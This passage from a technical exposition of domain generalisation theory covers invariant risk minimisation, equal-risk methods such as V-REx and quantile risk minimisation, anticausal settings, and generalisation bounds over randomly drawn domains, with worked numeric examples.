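Constant noise is also one of the assumptions under which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that an invariant predictor minimises the worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues had asserted such a link without stating a proof. Ahuja and colleagues assume that

- some representation $\Phi^*$ has the same conditional mean $m(z)=\mathbb E^e[Y\mid\Phi^*(X)=z]$ in every domain,
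- the conditional variance of $Y$ given $\Phi^*(X)$ is a constant $\xi^2$ in every domain and for every $z$, and
- the set contains at least one domain, $e_0$, in which the rest of the input says nothing more about the label once $\Phi^*(X)$ is known.

With squared error, no predictor then has a lower worst-case risk than $m\circ\Phi^*$. To see why, note first that the invariant predictor's risk is $\xi^2$ in every domain, so its worst case is $\xi^2$ as well. Any other predictor $f$ has to face the domain $e_0$, where

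$$R^{e_0}(f)\ \ge\ \mathbb E^{e_0}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]=\mathbb E^{e_0}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid \Phi^*(X))\big]=\xi^2 .$$

The inequality holds because no prediction from $X$ can beat the conditional mean, and the first equality holds because the rest of $X$ is useless for prediction in $e_0$. The domain $e_0$ must belong to $\mathcal E$ but need not be in the training data. In the running example with the label's noise held at 10, the domain with $X_2\leftarrow5$ can serve as $e_0$.

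The conclusion can fail without a domain like $e_0$. In the example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, the equation for the effect $Z$ never changed, so a predictor using only $Z$ did better than the causal one in every domain.

The conclusion can also fail if the variance of the label's noise differs between domains. Suppose the set contains two domains, both with variance 10 for $X_1$. In the first, the label's noise has variance 20 and $X_2$ is as informative as before. In the second, the label's noise has variance 10 and $X_2\leftarrow0$. The causal rule has risks of 20 and 10, while predicting with the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives risks of 5.25 and 12.5. Averaging lowers the worst-case risk from 20 to 12.5 because $X_2$ is still useful in the noisier domain, where the causal rule does badly.

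However, equal risk is not necessary for worst-case optimality. The set of all valid interventions with label-noise variance up to 20 includes a domain with variance 20 and $X_2\leftarrow5$, in which every rule has a risk of at least 20. The causal rule's risk never exceeds 20, so the rule is still optimal although its risk varies. This holds because the other inputs are useless in the domain where the invariant predictor does worst.

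This also explains the third condition on valid interventions. If the label's noise had no upper limit, every rule would have an infinite worst-case risk and the comparison would be empty. Arjovsky and colleagues note that one can drop the condition by subtracting a baseline for each domain from the risk. If the baseline is the variance of the label's noise there, the causal rule scores exactly 0 in every domain. (The developer would have to know the noise level of domains that nobody has observed, so this is more useful in a definition than in an algorithm.)

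Ahuja and colleagues mention a similar earlier result by Koyama and Yamaguchi. It covers more loss functions but requires the whole label distribution to be invariant, not just its mean and variance.

These results concern the predictor that IRM is supposed to find. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask whether solving IRM's bi-level problem would find it. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let the set of domains contain every joint distribution in which $Y$ given $X_1$ has one fixed distribution, without assuming a structural equation model. Because they require this label distribution, and not just the optimal predictor, to be the same in every domain, the running example fits their setting only if the label's noise is also the same in every domain.

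For squared error, they prove that every solution of the bi-level problem minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions:

1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains.
2. The training domains together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
3. The feature space has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
4. The label has a continuous probability density given $X_1$.

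For cross-entropy, the fourth condition gives way to another, that at least two labels are possible for every value of $X_1$.

The theorem does not need constant noise, which may seem odd after the two-domain example. Its set of domains is large enough to include ones where $X_1$ takes only its hardest values and $X_2$ is pure noise, so the worst domain for the invariant predictor is again one where nothing besides $X_1$ helps with prediction.

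The main difficulty is the first condition, which assumes that invariance carries over from the training domains to the rest. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found sufficient conditions for it in their general setting, although earlier work had found some for linear models. Strictly speaking, Colored MNIST violates it. If a representation discards the whole image, the label distribution given that representation is the same in both training domains, because they contain the same mix of labels. It would be different in a domain with more high digits. IRM would not select this representation anyway, because its risk is high, so the condition is probably stronger than necessary. The theorem also assumes an exact solution of the bi-level problem and does not cover IRMv1.

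### Searching for equal risk

If the causal rule has equal risk, a developer could try to find it by looking for equal risk directly. Krueger and colleagues do this with a method called V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation. It adds the variance of the $n$ training risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^{n}R^e(f)+\beta\,\text{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^n(f)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$, this objective is the same as ERM when the domains are of equal size, and a large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. On Colored MNIST, where a model has equal risk across domains if it relies on shape but not if it relies on colour, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, close to IRM's 66.9%.

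The penalty can make a model worse in its easier domain without making it better anywhere else. Krueger and colleagues justify this as extrapolation, with a related objective called MM-REx. Unlike robust optimisation, MM-REx allows negative weights on the training risks, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^n\lambda_e R^e(f).$$

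Suppose a model has risks of 1 and 2 in two domains and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$. The worst weights are $-1$ and $2$, which give a risk of 3, extending the trend from the first domain to the second by one more step. A model with a risk of 1.8 in both domains scores 1.8 for any $\lambda_{\min}$, so MM-REx selects it here, whereas ERM would select the first model. The lower $\lambda_{\min}$ is, the more the objective penalises differences between the risks.

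Equal risk identifies the causal rule if the inputs include all causes of the label, the domains differ only by interventions on the inputs, and the lowest achievable risk is the same for every input. For linear structural equations and squared error, Krueger and colleagues prove that it is enough to set each input to three different constants in turn. We can check this in the running example with the label's noise held at 10. For the rule $aX_1+bX_2$, setting $X_2\leftarrow c$ gives a risk of

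$$10(1-a)^2+10+b^2c^2 .$$

The constants 5 and −5 give the same risk whatever $b$ is, but requiring a third constant to give that risk too forces $b=0$. Setting $X_1\leftarrow c$ gives a risk of $(1-a)^2c^2+10$, so requiring equal risks forces $a=1$ in the same way. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of the residuals to match across domains, whereas here only the risk has to match.

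In the original training domains, where the label's noise varies, the same search goes wrong. The risk of $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$s\big[(a+b-1)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2 ,$$

which is the same at $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if the bracket is zero. That requires $a=0$ and $b=1$, so the only linear rule with equal risk is "predict $X_2$". V-REx prefers it to the causal rule at any value of $\beta$, because both the sum and the variance of its risks are lower. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly, and IRM well, when the label's noise varies between domains. Their explanation is that V-REx cannot distinguish a model that fits badly from a domain that is inherently noisy.

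More generally, let $v_1$, $v_Y$ and $v_2$ be the noise variances in the equations for $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$. The risk is $v_1(a+b-1)^2+v_Y(1-b)^2+v_2b^2$. Each variance that changes between domains has to have a coefficient of zero for the risk to stay the same. Starting from variances of 10, 10 and 1, this gives:

| Variances that change independently | Best linear rule with equal risk | Its risk |
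|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ only | $\tfrac{1}{11}X_1+\tfrac{10}{11}X_2$ | 0.91 |
| $v_2$, with or without $v_1$ | $X_1$ | 10 |
| $v_Y$, with or without $v_1$ | $X_2$ | 1 |
| $v_Y$ and $v_2$ | none | – |

The first row also shows a limitation of IRM. If only the equation for $X_1$ changes, the distribution of the label given both inputs is the same in every training domain. The rule in that row therefore has all three properties and a lower risk than any competitor, but it still fails if someone sets $X_2$ to a large constant. Neither method can identify $X_2$ as spurious if its equation is the same in all the training domains.

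Equal risk has an advantage when a model is too weak to do well on every kind of input. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a model that has to guess whether the next input is of type A or type B. Suppose that the loss is 4 for missing an A and 1 for missing a B, and that A inputs make up 30% of one training domain and 50% of another. ERM and robust optimisation both produce a model that always guesses A. Its risk is 0.7 and 0.5 in the training domains, but 1 in a domain with only B inputs. The only policy with equal risk guesses A 80% of the time. Its risk is 0.8 whatever the mix, which is the lowest possible worst case. The invariance constraint in IRM does not help with this kind of shift.

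To test this, Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour also differed between the training domains. They tried 340 random settings of the training parameters for each method at each level of imbalance. At some of the stronger imbalances, IRM never did better than guessing. V-REx beat guessing in 4.4% of trials when the classes were imbalanced, 23.7% when the digits were and 2.0% when the shades were, so a developer would still need luck or a way to recognise the right settings.

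### Quantile risk minimisation

The quantile objective of Eastwood and colleagues also leads to equal risk, although it starts from a distribution over domains. Their algorithm fits a smooth curve to the training risks to estimate the level that the risk in a new domain stays under with probability $\alpha$. The curve has a tail beyond the largest observed risk, so the method allows for domains worse than any in training.

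If the curve is a normal distribution, the objective is

$$\hat\mu_f+z_\alpha\,\hat\sigma_f ,$$

where $\hat\mu_f$ and $\hat\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks. The multiplier $z_\alpha$ is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, about 1.6 at 0.95 and about 3.1 at 0.999. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it grows without limit, so the standard deviation has to go to zero if any model in the class has equal risks. The result is the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk. V-REx has the same limit, since it differs mainly in penalising the variance instead of the standard deviation.

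Eastwood and colleagues also give conditions under which this limit is the causal predictor. The label must be a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, $Y=\beta^\top X+N$, the model must be linear, and the loss must be squared error. The causal predictor must itself have equal risk. Finally, no other linear rule may have equal risk at or below the causal one's. If $\delta$ is the difference between the true coefficients and the model's, the last condition says that

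$$0\ \ge\ \delta^\top\mathbb E^e[XX^\top]\,\delta+2\,\delta^\top\mathbb E^e[NX],\quad\text{with the same value in every domain } e,$$

has only the solution $\delta=0$. The right-hand side is the model's risk minus the causal predictor's.

Requiring the lowest equal risk, rather than any equal risk, reduces the number of interventions needed. In the running example with the label's noise at 10, a single extra domain with $X_2\leftarrow5$ is enough, because the risk there, $10(1-a)^2+10+25b^2$, exceeds 10 for every rule except the causal one. The constant must be nonzero, because with $X_2\leftarrow0$ the rule $X_1+\tfrac{20}{21}X_2$ also has a risk of 10 in both domains. In general, only the effects of the label need such interventions. The other inputs need only vary sufficiently independently of one another.

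All of this still requires the causal predictor to have equal risk in every domain, which no choice of $\alpha$ can bring about. Whether unequal risk matters depends on what the developer wants. If the label's noise can grow but the equation for $X_2$ stays fixed, the rule "predict $X_2$" keeps its risk of 1 while the causal rule's risk rises with the noise. A developer who only wants stable performance would then be right to choose $X_2$, but not one who wants to know the label's causes or expects the equation for $X_2$ to change.

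### When the label causes the inputs

In the problems discussed so far, some of the inputs cause the label, and that relation stays fixed. In an anticausal problem, such as recognising a disease from a photograph, the label causes features of the input, and this is the relation that stays fixed. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, begin with the example of a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic damage in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, possibly because of lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

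Wang and Veitch treat such nuisance factors as unobserved causes of the photograph that do not cause the label. A hidden common cause links them to the label, and domains differ only in how that common cause is distributed. For instance, staff might leave the lights on more often for patients with poor eyesight. The features worth keeping, such as a damaged blood vessel, are those that would be the same if the nuisance factors had been different. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description, and the value of invariance differs between them.

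| Structure | Example | What is the same in every domain | Consequence for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded descendant | predicting a disease from tests that reflect its causes and its effects | the label's distribution given the features | one predictor is optimal everywhere |
| Anticausal | predicting a disease from a photograph | the features' distribution given the label | the risk changes with the label frequencies |
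| Confounded outcome | predicting from a review's text whether a reader will find it helpful | the features' distribution | no guarantee |

IRM assumes the confounded descendant structure, where the stable features are the causal parents of the label. In the review example, the hidden cause also affects the label directly, because cheerful readers are quicker to call a review helpful. If readers of book reviews are more cheerful than readers of electronics reviews, the same text can have a different chance of being labelled helpful in the two domains, and discarding the writer's tone does not fix this.

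In the anticausal case, a model built on the stable features treats each label the same way in every domain, and only the proportions of the labels change. If it was trained in domain $e$, its risk in a new domain $e'$ is

$$R^{e'}(w\circ\Phi)=\mathbb E^{e}\!\left[\frac{P^{e'}(Y)}{P^{e}(Y)}\,\ell\big(w(\Phi(X)),Y\big)\right].$$

Suppose the model misses 20% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. Its error rate is 6.5% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and 11% in a clinic where 40% do. Between the two clinics, the risk can grow at most by a factor equal to the largest ratio of label frequencies, which is 4 here. Wang and Veitch think label frequencies usually change little in practice, so they expect invariance to help in many anticausal problems, but they offer no measurements of these changes.

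The best prediction changes as well. If a photograph's features are three times as common among patients with the disease as among the others, the probability of disease is 25% in the first clinic and 67% in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so IRM's constraint generally has no useful solution. Wang and Veitch fix this by weighting the examples so that every domain has the same label frequencies, and then applying the constraint. They say that people who use IRM often balance the labels already, usually without reporting it. Balancing the labels means assuming that the distribution of the features given the label is stable across domains, instead of the distribution of the label given the features.

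Colored MNIST can't be used to tell which of these assumptions a method relies on, because its labels are evenly split in every domain. Suppose 70% of the images in a new domain are labelled 1. If this is because 90% of the digits are high (5 to 9), the label still agrees with the shape 75% of the time for every digit, so the shape classifier stays optimal. If someone instead picked more images labelled 1, the share of images with that label rises from 75% to 87.5% among the high digits and from 25% to about 44% among the low ones (0 to 4). The shape classifier is right 75% of the time in both cases, but in the second case it is no longer optimal for it to be 75% confident in every answer. In a simpler version of the same task, Wang and Veitch found that IRM failed when the label frequencies differed between domains.

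## The complexity view and bounds for newly drawn domains

The guarantees for a causal predictor depend on which structural equations stay fixed and on how the label's noise behaves. A developer who wants to screen retinas in a country's clinics may know neither. But if the training clinics are a random sample of all the country's clinics, the next clinic is another draw from the same population, and the developer can estimate the error there without knowing why clinics differ.

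In 2011, Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott analysed domain generalisation using the two-level sampling model, in which the $n$ training domains and any new ones are independent draws from $Q$, and each training domain supplies $m$ independent examples. The aim is a low average-case risk $R_{\text{avg}}$.

Suppose that 5% of the domains in $Q$ are beaches, where the grass detector fails. Five training domains have a 77% chance of including no beach, and extra photographs from those five would not change that. With 100 training domains, the chance is 0.6%. A kind of domain that is missing from a large sample is probably rare, so it adds little to the average-case risk.

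This argument does not require separating causes of the label from its effects. It holds even if there are hidden variables, and whether the domains differ in their inputs, in the relation between inputs and label, or in both. It also applies to ERM, which needs no domain labels. However, it assumes that the training domains are random draws from $Q$, which may not be true of real collections of hospitals or cameras.

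### Rademacher complexity

A low training loss is weak evidence if the class of models is rich enough to fit anything. Rademacher complexity measures this richness by how well the class can fit pure noise. Take $k$ examples, toss a fair coin for each to get a sign $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

$$\text{Rad}_k(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\sigma_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big].$$

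If the class contains a single model, the complexity is 0, because the signs cancel on average. If the class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers, some model is wrong exactly where the sign is $+1$. On average, half the signs are $+1$, so the complexity is one half, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

Most classes used in theory fall in between, with a complexity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. For a finite class of $N$ models, a standard inequality bounds the complexity by $\sqrt{\ln N/(2k)}$. With 1,000 models, this bound is 0.19 for 100 examples and 0.019 for 10,000. Linear models with a limit on the size of their weights follow the same pattern, and a tighter limit gives a lower complexity.

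### The bound and its proof

Write $\hat R(f)$ for the average training loss over all $mn$ examples. For losses between 0 and 1 that do not change faster than the prediction, Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)\le \hat R(f)+G_{mn}+G_n,\qquad G_k=2\,\text{Rad}_k(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)} .$$

$G_{mn}$ and $G_n$ each consist of a complexity term and a sampling term, so the bound adds four terms to the training loss. It holds for every model in the class at once, including the one training selects. $\text{Rad}_n$ is the complexity on a sample with one example from each domain.

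The proof splits the gap between average-case risk and training loss into two parts:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)-\hat R(f)=\underbrace{R_{\text{avg}}(f)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nR^{e_j}(f)}_{\text{unseen domains}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nR^{e_j}(f)-\hat R(f)}_{\text{unseen examples}} .$$

The second part uses a nearly standard argument from learning theory. The $mn$ examples come from different distributions, but the standard proof only requires them to be independent. Replacing one example changes the largest gap over the class by at most $1/(mn)$, so the gap is close to its expected value by McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function that no single input can change much.

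We bound the expected value by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same domains. Swapping an example with its imaginary counterpart leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can decide each swap by a coin toss. These coin tosses are the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. This argument gives the two terms that contain $mn$.

For the first part, Li and colleagues repeat the argument with whole domains in place of examples. Each domain counts as one data point, and its "loss" is the model's risk there. Replacing a domain changes the gap by at most $1/n$, and the swapping argument produces a complexity based on $n$ risks. A risk is an average over examples, which is harder to match to random signs than a single loss, so $\text{Rad}_n$ is an upper limit for this complexity. (The step can lose a lot. If all the domains are identical, the gap for unseen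 domains is zero, yet the bound still contains both terms in $n$.)

For a typical class, the bound therefore shrinks at the rate

$$\frac1{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

More examples per domain reduce only the first term. The next table divides 10,000 labelled examples among different numbers of domains and uses $\delta=0.05$, which gives 90% confidence.

| Domains $n$ | Examples from each, $m$ | $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ | $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2mn)}$ |
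|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.82 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With five domains, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible loss, so it is uninformative however low the training loss is. The domain sampling term falls below 1 at 17 domains and below one half at 67, but the bound also includes the complexity terms. With 1,000 domains of ten examples each and a class of 1,000 models, all four terms add up to 0.32.

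This bound implies that a developer with a fixed labelling budget should prefer many domains to many examples from each. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) contains a related result for decisions that minimise an expected loss. The guarantee for new distributions becomes valid as the number of source distributions grows, even if the number of examples from each stays finite.

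In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) argues that each domain needs some minimum number of examples, however many domains there are. But the proof assumes that one pooled model fits the training domains at least as well as separate models fitted to each, when the reverse is true. Two domains with opposite labels are a counterexample to the theorem.

### What the bound implies for training

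Ordinary learning also involves a trade-off between fit and complexity, but new domains add the term $\text{Rad}_n$, which is larger than $\text{Rad}_{mn}$. The best model for new domains should therefore be simpler than the best model for new examples from the old domains.

Li and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers on features from a pre-trained vision model, using six image benchmarks. The classifiers that did best on unseen domains always had stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, than those that did best on the training domains. They recommend choosing the regularisation strength by leaving out whole domains. At new camera-trap locations, this gave an accuracy of 45.4%, against 38.8% when leaving out random examples. The gain was smaller on most of the other benchmarks, and one showed no gain.

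Testing on held-out domains also gives a better guarantee than the bound. If a developer fixes a model and then tests it on 100 fresh domains from $Q$, the model's average-case risk exceeds the average test loss by at most 0.11, with 90% confidence. This guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, requires no measure of complexity, and holds for a model of any size.

The lack of a complexity term matters for neural networks. A network that can fit any labels on $n$ examples has the maximum complexity of one half, so the term $2\,\text{Rad}_n$ alone is 1. Limits on the network's weights can bring it down. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) instead measures how much the trained model depends on its data. With losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between training loss and average-case risk is at most

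$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sqrt{\tfrac12 I(W;D_j)}+\frac1{mn}\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{\tfrac12 I(W;Z_{ij}\mid D_j)} .$$

$W$ is the trained model, $D_j$ is a training domain and $Z_{ij}$ is an example from it. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The split into unseen domains and unseen examples is the same as before, but a huge network can now have a small bound if no single domain has much influence on $W$. For example, if $I(W;D_j)$ is 0.02 for every domain, the first sum is 0.1.

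### From the average domain to most domains

A low average can hide a few domains in which the model fails. Li and colleagues therefore add Cantelli's inequality, which limits how far a random quantity exceeds its mean, given its variance. For a new domain $e$ from $Q$, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

$$R^e(f)\le R_{\text{avg}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\text{Var}_{e'\sim Q}\big[R^{e'}(f)\big]} .$$

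At $\kappa=10\%$, this adds three standard deviations to the average, compared with 4.4 at 5% and 9.9 at 1%. The next table applies the inequality to the grass and shape detectors from the comparison of average-case and worst-case risk, and to a diagnostic model with more moderate variation.

| Model | Average risk | Standard deviation across domains | Limit for 90% of domains | Limit for 95% | Limit for 99% |
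|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | 10% | 3 points | 19% | 23% | 40% |
| Grass detector | 9.25% | 18.5 points | 65% | 90% | none |
| Shape detector | 15% | 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The shape detector is an equal-risk predictor, so its risk has no variance across domains and the second term vanishes. We can then make $\kappa$ as small as we like, so the complexity view's bound on average-case risk also bounds the risk in essentially every domain, which is the kind of guarantee the invariance view seeks.

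Li and colleagues mention IRM among the methods that aim for this, but an invariant predictor has equal risk across domains only under further conditions, such as constant label noise. Equalising the risks in the training domains, as V-REx does, is not enough either, because the variance in the inequality is over all of $Q$. With few training domains, equal training risks are weak evidence about risks in the other domains.

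A developer who does not know the variance can use the fact that it never exceeds the average risk when losses lie between 0 and 1. If $A$ is an upper bound on the average-case risk, the limit becomes

$$A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}A},$$

with confidence $1-(2\delta+\kappa)$. For $A=5\%$ and $\kappa=10\%$, this is 72%.

Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives a lower limit here of $A/\kappa$, or 50%. It is at least as good as Cantelli's inequality whenever Cantelli's limit is below 1, so Cantelli's is worth using only if the developer has separate evidence that the variance is small. Even with Markov's inequality, a limit of 50% error in nine out of ten domains requires $A=5\%$, and the domain sampling term alone exceeds that until there are about 6,600 training domains.

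Both limits increase with $A$. Li and colleagues conclude that the degree of complexity that is best for the average should also be best for the worst case. The best degrees for the two were similar in their experiments. The conclusion would be unsafe as a general rule, because it concerns the bounds, and the two risks themselves can rank models differently, as they do with the grass and shape detectors.

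### Whether another method could converge faster

The bound describes what ERM achieves, and a better method might need fewer domains. In 2024, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues addressed this question in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a revised and retitled version of the paper by Li, Gouk and Hospedales. The first version allowed any kind of shift, but the revision states its theorems for covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes.

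They first bound ERM's excess risk, the gap between the trained model $\hat f$ and the best model in the class, $f^*$:

$$\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{avg}}(\hat f)\big]-R_{\text{avg}}(f^*)\le 2\,\text{Rad}_{mn}(\mathcal F)+2\,\text{Rad}_n(\mathcal F),$$

where the complexities are now averages over possible training sets. ERM picks the model with the lowest training loss, so $\hat f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the training data. It can be worse on new domains only to the extent that its training loss was too optimistic, and the complexity terms limit that. The proof of this bound never uses covariate shift.

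(The revision also contains a version that holds with high probability, in which the only sampling term shrinks with $mn$. That version cannot be right. With one fixed model and one training domain, the complexity terms are zero, and it would imply that enough examples from a single hospital reveal the average over all hospitals. The 2022 bound, with its separate term in $n$, avoids this problem.)

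For the lower bound, Gouk and colleagues consider the minimax excess risk: the excess risk of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it. Let $C_k$ be the largest Rademacher complexity of the models' predictions on any $k$ examples. For yes-or-no predictions scored as right or wrong, the minimax excess risk is at least

$$\frac{C_{2mn}+C_{2n}}2-\frac{C_{mn}+C_n}4 .$$

If $C_k$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, this has the same rate as the upper bound, $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$.

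The proof combines two extreme problems. In one, all domains are identical, so the task is ordinary learning from $mn$ examples. In the other, each domain consists of a single input repeated $m$ times. The repeats add no information, so the learner in effect has $n$ examples. An algorithm must handle both kinds of problem if it has no information about which one it has been given.

Covariate shift makes this result stronger, because an algorithm that must handle every kind of shift must also handle covariate shift. But the bounds match only in their rate, and their constants differ by a factor of at least about ten. Since the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, a better method might need only a hundredth as many domains without contradicting the theorem.

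Gouk and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest problems may be uninteresting in practice, and they study two narrower settings, one that limits the distance between domains and one that limits their density ratios. Li and colleagues had already noted that causal assumptions might allow faster rates on the problems that satisfy them.

### When labels differ between domains

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound for a different kind of shift, in which the labels vary between domains. All domains share the same $k$ possible inputs, and random bits drawn for each domain determine the labels of those inputs. The learner must find the best classifier for the mixture of all domains. A number $h$ between 0 and 1 measures how one-sided the bits are, with $h=0$ allowing fair coin tosses and $h=1$ leaving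 no randomness.

Even with unlimited data from each of the $n$ training domains, the excess risk on the hardest such problem is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{k-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}\right),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes that the class can label the $k$ inputs in every possible way and that $n$ is at least its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a class can do this. Unlimited data reveals a domain's bits exactly, but they are still only one draw, much as asking one voter a million times is still a poll of one voter. When $h$ is small, halving the error takes four times as many domains.

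Wang, Wu and Zhang point out that standard benchmarks have few domains. Colored MNIST has three, including the test domain, and six other common image datasets have four to six. They also say the theorem predicts that future algorithms will fail on such data, but a result about the hardest problem in a large family cannot predict that. The running example has a structure that the hardest cases lack, so two domains determine its causal rule exactly.

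They also varied the number of training domains in Colored MNIST. Each training domain had its own probability that the colour disagreed with the label, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the test domain this probability was one half, so colour carried no information about the label.

| Training domains | ERM accuracy | IRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 69.6% |
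| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

The best possible accuracy without colour is 75%, so ERM came close. This is good evidence that more domains help, but the test was easy because the colour probabilities average out to one half, so pooling more domains makes the training data increasingly resemble the test domain. Pooling would not have this effect if the colours were reversed in the test domain.

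How much the training domains differ also matters. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, reply that large differences between a few training domains can make up for their small number. A version of the running example supports this claim. Suppose the label's noise has variance 10 in both domains, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one domain and 199 in the other. ERM on equal amounts of data from each then gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.09, because $X_2$ is unreliable in the second domain. If the noise in $X_2$ had variance 1 in both domains, the weight would be 0.91. Their general theorems are less convincing, since they apply to any estimator, including one that ignores the data.

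*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives further support to ERM. It proves a lower bound on the error in new domains and shows that, under some conditions, minimising the average training loss over the source domains comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. This does not require knowing or estimating how far the new domain is from the source domains. The results also imply a no-free-lunch theorem and may explain why specialised methods failed to beat ERM on the DomainBed benchmarks.

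### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, seek a classifier with an error of at most $\tau$ in all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of newly drawn domains, rather than one with low average-case risk. They assume that some classifier in the class does better than $\tau$ by a margin in every domain that $Q$ can produce, and nothing else about how domains are related.

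Their measure of difficulty carries the VC dimension over from inputs to domains. A class of models **shatters** a set of domains, at threshold $\tau$ and margin $\alpha$, if for every way of splitting the set in two there is a model with

- an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain of the first part, and
- an error above $\tau$ in every domain of the second.

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter. To shatter two hospitals, the class needs a model that works in both, one that works only in the first, one that works only in the second, and one that works in neither. We then can't infer from a model's success in one hospital whether it works in the other. If all the domains are similar enough that no model can do well in one and badly in another, the dimension is at most 1, however complex the class.

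The algorithm chooses the model whose largest error over the training domains is lowest. With enough examples from each domain to estimate these errors accurately, the fraction of domains in which it exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This shrinks almost like $1/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt n$, because, as in the beach calculation, a model that fails in 5% of domains has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding in all 100 randomly drawn training domains. The dimension $d$ accounts for the algorithm's choice among many models. The faster rate does not contradict the lower bounds on average-case risk, because it applies to the fraction of bad domains and depends on the assumption that one model meets the threshold everywhere.

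Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to the factor $\log^2 n$, although it holds for a slightly stricter threshold and may require adding a few domains to the family. They also show that $d$ is at most on the order of the VC dimension times $\log(1/\alpha)$. Any class that can be learned from examples in the ordinary sense can therefore also be learned from domains.

Pooled ERM can fail at this task. Suppose one model errs on 30% of cases in every domain, while another makes no errors in half the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the rest. ERM selects the second model because its average error of 25% is lower, whereas the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues selects the first.

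The algorithm is robust optimisation without baselines, which relied heavily on $X_2$ in the running example. This is consistent with the guarantee, because relying on $X_2$ is safe if $Q$ only produces domains in which the equation for $X_2$ stays the same. Relying on $X_2$ fails when someone sets it to a large constant, but the guarantee does not cover domains that $Q$ never produces.

### Bounds for an arbitrary unseen domain

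In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*), Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether $Q$ exists, since it would be a probability distribution over the infinite-dimensional space of all possible domains. This objection seems weak, because drawing a patient at random already defines a distribution over domains, and probability theory has standard ways to construct distributions over distributions. A more serious doubt is whether the domains in a real dataset are random draws.

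Their alternative is to bound the risk in any single new domain. They divide a model's features into three groups:

- features with the same distribution in all domains, old and new,
- features with the same distribution in all training domains but a different one in some new domain, and
- features whose distribution varies between training domains.

The dangerous features are in the second group. If all the cats in the training domains are black and all the dogs are white, colour seems to be a stable predictor of the animal, but a classifier that relies on it will mislabel a white cat.

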